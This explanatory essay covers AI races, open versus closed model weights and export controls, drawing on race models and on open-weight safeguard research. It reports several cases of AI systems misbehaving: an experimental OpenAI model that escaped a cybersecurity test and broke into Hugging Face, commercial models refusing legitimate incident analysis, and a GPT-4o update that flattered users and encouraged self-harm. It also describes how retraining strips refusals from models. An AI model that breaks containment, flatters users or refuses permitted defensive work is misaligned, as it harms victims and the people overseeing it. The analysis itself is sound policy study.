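# Why a race to build advanced AI makes it hard to both share the technology and regulate it

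## The two demands and how they came into conflict

Since the mid-2010s, people who build, govern and criticise advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made two demands. One is to share it, so that its power and benefits spread and no company or state monopolises them. The other is to restrain it, so that nobody uses it to cause a disaster and no developer builds a system that people cannot stop. Often the same person makes both demands. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, brings them into conflict, because anything a developer shares also reaches its rivals, and those rivals may still build what it holds back.

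### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. During training, the developer's software feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (chips and machine time) can run the model.

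Training a model takes far more compute than copying it. A US export rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips, running at full speed without a fault, would need a little under four months. If the finished model has a trillion weights of one byte each, it fills a terabyte, which a gigabit-per-second connection can move in just over two hours. These are round numbers and describe no particular model, but no plausible correction would close the gap between training and copying. Someone who copies the file also doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that came before the final run.

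A copy of a model has limits, though, because running it takes compute for every answer and making a better one takes another large training run. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer recalls objecting to OpenAI's early plans for openness because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a frontier developer. Instead, he writes, people who download a model can use it but not improve upon it. They can still alter it, and he points out that a stranger can retrain a model to carry out hacking requests it was trained to refuse.

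Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, and customers send their requests there. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, notes that people often call open-weight models "open source", which is imprecise because their developers seldom release the training data or code. Several forms of release lie between fully open and fully closed. Most importantly for the dispute, the developer of a closed model can still refuse requests, cut off customers or tighten safeguards after release, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do so for copies that others already have.

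### What each side wants

The demand to share is partly about power. If AI comes to do much of the world's work, whoever controls access to it can set the terms for everyone else. Astral Codex Ten describes the alternatives as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Someone who holds a model's weights owns the tool, while a customer of a closed service can use it only as long as the company allows. The other arguments are more practical. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by a large group of companies, argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on strong models without paying for training, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that open weights help security, because attackers already use AI and defenders need models of comparable ability, and because outsiders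 can find faults in a model they can inspect. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Many of the signatories also stand to earn money from openness. Shepard (2026) observed in Fortune that wider adoption of open-weight models would raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia, which signed the letter. This financial interest is a reason to check the letter's claims, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

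Those who demand restraint worry mainly about two dangers. One is misuse, such as a person using a model to break into computers or help make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of both, along with economic disruption, and argues that commercial competition makes them worse. It proposes slowing the growth of capabilities until safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, so he too has a stake in which rules governments adopt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers can change the odds of disaster, which depend on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

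Misuse and loss of control call for different kinds of restraint. Keeping the weights private makes it harder for a criminal to misuse a model, but it does much less to stop a model from escaping its own developer. This happened in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. By Hall's account, Hugging Face's staff first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model.

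Both camps can cite that case. The attacker was an experimental model held by its own developer, and an open model helped the victim. Open models also help attackers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Neither report establishes whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall.

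People can consistently want advanced AI to be both shared and regulated. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit, its founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, reproduces the statement but ends it with "as is possible safely". The word "safely" adds the second demand to the first. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that eleven years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still named two dangers: that humans lose control of AI systems, and that one person or company gains too much power. Sharing the technology is a natural answer to the second danger but can make the first worse.

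### Two developers and one decision

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, build frontier models, and Alder is six months ahead. Alder finishes a model that is good at writing software and at finding security holes in other people's software. Alder's managers must decide whether to publish the model's weights.

If Alder publishes the model, hospitals and universities can run it on their own machines, and nobody has to depend on Alder's goodwill. Birch also gets the model the same day, for free. It can sell access to the model, train its own models on the outputs (distillation), and use its compute to build a successor instead of catching up. Criminals can download the model too and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Alder's six-month lead shrinks but doesn't disappear, because Birch still lacks the data, methods and chips that will go into Alder's next model.

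If Alder withholds the weights, it keeps its lead and can still cut off a customer who uses the model to attack somebody, but everyone else has to rent the technology on Alder's terms. The security benefit lasts until Birch finishes a comparable model, and Birch has a good reason to publish its weights because it is behind and free weights attract users. Alder could use its six-month lead to test the model and warn software makers about the security holes, but every month its engineers spend on this instead of the next model shortens that lead.

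Alder needs a lead to be cautious, and sharing its technology reduces that lead. This would be less of a problem if Alder and Birch could trust each other to wait, or if there were no reward for being first. Neither is true in a race, because each developer gains from being first and can go faster by taking less care.

The same reasoning applies to countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that US companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. She reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

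### The parties

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, but OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic did not. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai became known for their open-weight models. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

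Chinese models trail the best American ones, but estimates of the gap vary by source and date. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cites a US Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and suggests that the gap for Chinese models could since have grown to as much as nine months.

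The US and Chinese governments each want incompatible things, and their leaders more or less admit it. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI has "some bad elements" which need careful management, but in the same speech he rejected any "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, in a letter quoted by Axios, described a "dual mandate" to win the race against China and handle the security problems that come with it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees a similar conflict in a speech by Xi Jinping, who called for open source and sharing, and a little later for security and "controllability". Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

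Academics, journalists and bloggers make up the rest of the cast. They disagree among themselves about as much as the companies do.

### Timeline

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI's founders announce the company as a non-profit and promise to encourage publication of its research.
- 7 October 2022: The US government introduces the controls on China's access to advanced chips that BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* later refers to.
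- 13 January 2025: The US Commerce Department announces export controls on the weights of the most heavily trained closed models.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases a capable open-weight reasoning model.
- July 2026: An experimental OpenAI model breaks out of a test and into Hugging Face.
- 17 July 2026: Xi Jinping calls for both openness and controllability in AI.
- 24 July 2026: Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies publish their letter in favour of open weights.
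- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his call to slow the pace of AI development.
- 16 October 2026: China's Ministry of Commerce publishes a draft to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, AI among them, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department releases a chip rule that extends to remote use of chips in foreign data centres, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

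### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the argument goes wrong because people answer one of three independent questions and believe they have answered another. The first is whether a developer should share its models, and in what form. The second is whether a government should set binding rules for developers in its own jurisdiction. The third is whether to deny the technology to rivals through measures such as export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries or users.

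People's positions support this. Amodei wants regulation, and The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* quotes him asking for rules that cover every US frontier company. He also wants to limit China's access to the technology, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his support for restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going there. His company, Anthropic, supports open-weight models only if they lack dangerous capabilities, according to Astral Codex Ten. The July letter calls for sharing and warns against "premature restrictions on open models". It says almost nothing about limiting rivals' access, and Shepard notes that it never mentions China.

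Early in Trump's second term, his administration promoted exports of American chips, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*, but by November 2026 it was tightening controls on them. Its reluctance to regulate American developers hardly changed in that time.

Beijing combines sharing and regulation in another way. Xi has endorsed open source. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planners are speeding up safety standards for developers, and that "world-leading" models could face limits on deployment abroad under the October draft. Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the flow of models but has chosen not to for now.

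The questions of openness and denial overlap in one way, since no government can deny a model to anyone once its developer has published the weights. Governments can still deny the chips needed to run the model at scale or to train its successor, so even if every model were open, they would have to decide whether to deny chips.

Keeping the questions apart also shows which of them an argument applies to. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep capable models from malicious actors elsewhere, since such models are already free to download. If he is right, a US ban on open weights would do little to prevent misuse. But his point has no bearing on whether US developers should have to test their unreleased models more carefully. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased one from a US developer.

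## What sharing AI can mean, and what each form gives away

A developer that promises to share AI might mean publishing a paper or handing over a working model, and a rival gains very different things from each. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people working on AI safety disagreed. Eight forms of sharing come up in the dispute.

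| What the developer shares | Who gains most | Can the developer take it back? | What a rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Researchers and other developers | No | Ideas for its next model |
| Training code | Developers with their own compute | No | A faster start on its next model |
| Training data | Developers, and researchers who study models | No | Material for its next model |
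| Weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | No | This model, and outputs to train on |
| Access to a hosted model | Customers | Yes, except for outputs they have saved | Use of this model, and outputs to train on |
| Safety methods | Everyone a rival's accident could hurt | No | A safer next model, sometimes a better one |
| Knowledge of capabilities and goals | Governments and others who must prepare | No, but it goes out of date | A view of how close the race is |
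| A share of the profits | Whoever holds the share | Depends on the contract | Money, and less reason to hurry |

Published research covers algorithms, training methods and results. Using an idea doesn't use it up, so publication spreads the benefit at little expense. It also helps rivals build, but only after a delay, because they still have to turn the idea into a working system. Companies still have selfish reasons to publish. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that good researchers want to make a name for themselves, so a company that forbids them to publish will find it harder to hire them.

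Training code is the software that turns data into a model. A rival that has it can skip months of programming but still has to pay for the compute. Code that only runs a finished model helps with little beyond using that model.

In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that he thought sharing training data was much like sharing code, with the added problem of users' privacy. He expected many data sets to matter for only one application, but developers now train general models on trillions of words and word fragments. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this training. A well-chosen general data set would therefore help a rival a good deal.

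A rival who gets the weights has the finished model but no record of how the developer made it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has a stake in the matter.

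Hosted access is the form of sharing that a developer can most easily take back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could do nothing about existing copies. Making a hosted model free lets more people use it, but they depend on the developer just as much as paying users do.

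Safety methods are ways of testing and controlling a model. A developer gains when its rivals use them too, since a rival's accident could hurt everyone. But some of these methods also improve the product. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably will please customers, so sharing it also helps rivals compete.

Developers can also tell outsiders what their models can do and what they expect to build next, or what their goals are and who makes the decisions. Governments can use information about capabilities to prepare, but rivals can also use it to work out how far behind they are. Information about goals can build trust if rivals believe it.

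Unlike the other forms, sharing profits passes on no technology. Bostrom mentions cross-holdings of stock, joint ventures and pledges of collaboration. If Birch owned part of Alder, it would earn money when Alder won, so it would have less reason to cut corners to overtake Alder. It still wouldn't know how to build Alder's model. An enforceable contract to share profits would be much more credible than a pledge. But sharing profits wouldn't satisfy people who want to spread power as well as money, since someone who receives a dividend may have no say in what the company does.

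### Bostrom's argument about openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether more openness in AI would be good for the world, leaving aside its effects on the company that practises it. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical, though he also considered openness about data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He did not list model weights, so applying his argument to open-weight models takes an extra step.

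The short-term case for publishing existing code and ideas is fairly simple, because more people can use them at almost no extra cost. Over a longer period, a rule that forces every developer to publish could slow progress, since a company that can't profit from its inventions may invest less in research. It could also speed progress up, because researchers would duplicate less of each other's work. Bostrom doesn't think anyone can say in general which effect is larger. He thinks progress probably gets faster when a single developer chooses to be more open, and he expects faster progress to be good on balance at this stage because of the economic gains. He names military uses and social control as areas to watch.

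The long term looks different because the AI is far more powerful. Bostrom considers systems with general ability at or above human level and describes two problems they create. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who command it to use it for the common good.

Openness affects the control problem mostly by bringing competitors closer together. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them come near the frontier and the leader's lead shrinks. If, for example, making a system safe takes six months of work that can't start until the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay in front, but one with a month's lead will fall behind any rival that skips it. When more developers are nearly level, it is more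 likely that at least one will skip the work, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

The same reasoning applies to safety measures that make the product worse. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead of the rest could use the safe system without falling behind.

His conclusions on the political problem are more mixed. A single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits when more developers are near the front. But many independent owners of powerful AI would also find it harder to coordinate, which could be disastrous if some future technology made attack much cheaper than defence. His example is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to guard against. If enough independent groups can make it, one of them will eventually release it, perhaps by accident.

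Openness may not even spread power, because that depends on what is scarce. Bostrom illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose building the AI takes *k* separate ideas, and a researcher finds each one at random at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. Over the same period, a group of *n* researchers finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

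If the lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, a group of ten has a 65% chance. If five ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the group succeeds about 12% of the time and the lone researcher 0.001%, a ratio of nearly 12,000 to 1. If others have already published four of the five ideas, the ratio drops to 6.5 to 1. Openness therefore helps small groups when ideas are scarce, but when compute is scarce it helps whoever has the most chips, because everyone has the same ideas. A frontier training run now takes more compute than all but a few companies and states can afford, which suggests that open research today helps a small laboratory less than it helps a large company that has fallen behind.

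Bostrom also sees ways openness makes AI safer. Developers get much more objective feedback about whether a system works than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Openness lets outsiders correct them. Outsiders may also be more willing than developers to work on safety, because it benefits everyone and a developer gains relatively little from it. If developers could count on a share of AI's benefits even after losing the race, they would have less reason to put speed before safety.

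He is sceptical of the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems that different developers build from the same public code might all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among AI systems might not protect people anyway.

He judges each form of openness differently. Openness about safety methods seems to him plainly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals is generally welcome. Openness about code and science is good in the short term but could be harmful near the end of the race. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but makes the race worse in at least one formal model. The verdict also depends on whose interests count. People who care mostly about those alive today have more reason to want fast, open development, because some will die waiting for its benefits, while people who give future generations equal weight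 will worry more about a permanent catastrophe.

None of this is based on measurements, and Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative. The argument about pausing also shows only that a lead makes caution possible, not that the leader will be cautious. A careless leader with a two-year lead may be worse than a careful one with a two-month lead.

His reasoning implies a somewhat milder result for sharing weights than for sharing code and research. Outside safety researchers get a real system to study. A rival that downloads a model also gets less help building the next one than a rival that learns the full method for making it, so the lead should shrink by less. This would change if models became good enough to do most AI research themselves, since a rival could then use the downloaded model to develop its successor.

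### The case for open weights

Users of an open-weight model can keep sensitive data on their own premises, work without an internet connection, and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. Fewer users can do this with the largest open-weight models, which, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, take substantial compute and expertise to run and retrain. A hospital may end up paying a hosting company instead. It can still choose its host and switch to another without changing models, which a customer of a closed model can do only if the developer allows it.

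That choice is also central to the argument from competition. When several companies can offer the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, but somebody has to pay for the training. Bostrom suggests that software companies in general can cover such costs by giving away one thing to raise demand for another, such as technical support. This can work well for a company that sells chips or cloud services. It is harder for a developer whose only product is the model, and a rule that made all developers publish their weights might leave less money for training the next model.

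Outside scrutiny is probably the strongest argument of the four. Researchers who study what happens inside a model often need its weights, and Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can also test the model with the tools that real attackers would use. A closed developer could give auditors full access in private, but it would then choose the auditors. Its stronger argument is that it can fix a flaw in a hosted model for all customers at once, while everyone who has a copy of an open model must install the fix, and some never will.

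Open release also lets defenders adapt a model to their own systems, but attackers can download it too. Tse and colleagues write that open release lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and reach attackers, and they don't claim to know that defenders do.

### The case against open weights

A developer normally guards against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the filters. The refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but further training can undo them.

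The evidence that such safeguards last is poor. Casper and colleagues surveyed the research on defences against this kind of retraining. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more, but when others attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model worse at everything else. Developers also seldom check whether their safeguards survive retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harm before release.

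Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable their safeguards, and report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. One skilled person can retrain a model and publish it for everyone else to use. Companies that retrain a model on harmless data for their own purposes can also weaken its refusals without noticing.

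A more promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is much less for anyone to bring back. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available, and cite studies in which it did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. One method took less than 1% of the compute used for training. However, filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, and OpenAI's researchers found that a version of it was ineffective for gpt-oss. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user provides. It is still unclear whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as they do in cybersecurity, the field where the dispute over open weights was sharpest in 2026.

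Supporters of open weights answer that an open model's risks should be compared with those of the tools people already have. Tse and colleagues call the difference marginal risk. If an open model offers only what criminals can get elsewhere, its release does little harm. Closed models aren't perfectly safe either. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

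This argument works well for a single release but less well for a series of them. Each new open model becomes part of what people already have, so the next one also looks like a small step, and the small steps add up. Open and closed models also still differ, because the developer of a hosted model can react to an attack even though its safeguards are weak. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their recommendation carries some weight because Z.ai staff helped write it, and a stricter standard would bind their own company.

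The case against open weights is mostly about misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of added risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.ai's interest points the other way on this question. Bostrom's argument also suggests an indirect risk that they don't consider in that list. If open weights shorten the leader's lead, the leader has less time to work on control.

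### A Chinese open-weight model and an attack on an American company

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with the view that closed models are safer. Forlini (2026) dates it to 9–13 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI attributes the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a more capable internal prototype. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

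Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who the attacker was, explains that the commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. To have AI reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions, staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with open models when the two companies made contact.

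Hugging Face says that a separate AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the attack, and that the company used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, afterwards for the analysis. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) instead reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack.

The example shows how access to a hosted model differs from having the weights. As a customer of a hosted model, Hugging Face could do only what the provider's safeguards permitted, even in an emergency and for a legitimate purpose. With the weights, it could decide for itself how to use the model. It didn't need Z.ai's training code or data, and it learned little about how to build a competing model. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn the model during the investigation, which made it dependable for Hugging Face, though the same property makes open weights dangerous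 in the hands of a criminal.

Hosted providers could fix part of the problem by checking who their customers are and letting verified investigators submit malicious code. That would still have required Hugging Face to send out the attacker's data and the stolen passwords and keys, which it mentions it could keep on its own systems by running the model itself. Hugging Face distributes open models and so had reason to make a stronger claim, but it concludes only that defenders should have a capable model ready to run themselves. It adds that the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

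The investigation also took resources that many victims lack. Hugging Face had the machines to run a large model and engineers who knew how, but a small company under the same attack might have had neither.

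## How a race rewards taking less care

Bostrom's worry about openness depends on the claim that a developer with a small lead has less time for caution than one with a large lead. A shrinking lead gives developers a reason to be less careful only when they are in a race. In many industries it does no such harm. A refrigerator maker whose rival is catching up, for example, will usually cut its prices or build a better refrigerator, which benefits its customers.

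### When competition becomes a race

A race is a competition in which competitors gain from being first and can go faster by taking less care. Ordinary competition usually lacks at least one of these features. The second company to sell a good refrigerator can still make money. Two drug companies pursuing the same patent gain a great deal from being first, but if a regulator requires the same trials from both, neither can finish sooner by skipping them. A regulator can therefore make a race safer without removing the reward for being first, provided it stops developers from saving time by taking less care.

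*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an AI race in which all parties put enormous value on being first, and it is faster and easier to build a highly capable system without regard for its safety than to build a safe one.

Hurrying in a race isn't always bad for the developers as a group. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who choose between safe work and unsafe work. Unsafe work goes *s* times as fast but may end in a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. When one big prize outweighs anything they can earn along the way, the outcome depends on how likely the setback is:

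- Below a probability of 1 − 1/*s*, the developers do best as a group if everyone hurries.
- Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they learn to be careful without any regulation.
- In between, they would all be better off being careful, but those who hurry do better individually and the others copy them.

If unsafe work goes 1.5 times as fast, this dilemma arises at probabilities from 33% to 78%. These limits reflect only the developers' own gains and losses, so a government that also counted harm to the public would want caution at lower probabilities. When the prize is far off and developers earn most of their money along the way, careful strategies usually win in the model.

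Developers may also race towards an outcome they expect to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This can be rational for a firm that would lose more if a rival got there first.

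### The winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. A central factor is how much a rival's victory would hurt a team. Each team has a capability, a number for how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

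The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is that team's enmity towards the winner. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred, since a company may simply expect to lose its market and a government may fear what another government would do with the technology.

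Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that Alder, the most capable, is ahead of Birch by a lead of Δ. If Alder chooses a safety level of *s*, Birch can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Birch's expected payoff from winning is then just under *s* − Δ, because its safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. If Birch lets Alder win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking Alder therefore doesn't pay as long as

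*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Alder wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, Alder's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. Alder would like to be safer, but if it chose 0.6, Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to Birch than the 0.3 it would get by letting Alder win. When Alder chooses 0.4, Birch gets no more than 0.2 whether or not it overtakes, so it has no reason to. If Alder's lead is only 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, Alder can be completely safe.

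The formula gives the most care Alder can take when Birch also chooses sensibly. If Birch dropped all its precautions, Alder could stay in front only with a safety level equal to its lead (0.2 in the first example), so a smaller lead would still mean less safety.

When enmity is high, even a large lead doesn't make the race safe. If American officials thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.8 would still leave a 20% chance of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

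The number of teams also matters, because with more teams the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Who competes with whom matters too. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races in which a few developers had many rivals and most had few. Unsafe development was much less common than when all developers had the same number of rivals.

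### What sharing does to the lead and to enmity

If Alder publishes research that halves its lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the safety level it can maintain also halves, from 0.4 to 0.2. This is a numerical example of Bostrom's argument. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, so sharing affects both parts of the fraction Δ/*e*. If Alder's openness also halves Birch's enmity, from 0.5 to 0.25, the safety level returns to 0.4.

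Sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. A small gift that pleases a rival without helping it much, such as a testing tool, may do this, but it becomes harder with larger gifts. If Alder shares so much that Birch catches up, Alder's safety level drops to zero unless Birch no longer cares at all who wins.

The effect of sharing also depends on who shares. When Birch publishes its work, Alder can use it too, so Alder's lead doesn't shrink and may even grow. In this model, therefore, a release by the second-place developer doesn't make the leader less careful. But the model leaves out criminals who download what Birch has published, so it doesn't show that the release is safe.

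Sharing profits could reduce enmity without reducing the lead. Bova and colleagues add to the model an agreement that the winner will give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner must give away half, and the developers value those causes as highly as their own success and believe the winner will pay, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, this doubles the winner's safety level to 0.8.

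In the model, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to almost nothing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a different kind of model. In it, two firms adjust their speed over time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and both face a common disaster if the technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace.

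The difference probably comes from the number of chances to react. Each team in the 2013 model chooses once, so learning about a rival can only frighten it. A firm that can change its speed later can agree to go slowly, then speed up if the other firm cheats, but only if it can see the cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, studies firms that can stop developing for good. Its basic argument that both firms will stop also depends on each seeing immediately whether the other has stopped, and on each trusting the other to be rational.

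Fudenberg and Koh also find that developers race perpetually when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Developers might therefore slow down on their own if they agreed that the danger was great.

### A model in which full openness slows the race

Competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) choose how fast to go, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be. Gan's race covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for research into more capable models. It always uses 5% for safety research, and the rest serves its customers.

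Going slowly helps because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. But going slowly also adds danger, because the laboratory spends more months running each dangerous model. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

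The main results are these:

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
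| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

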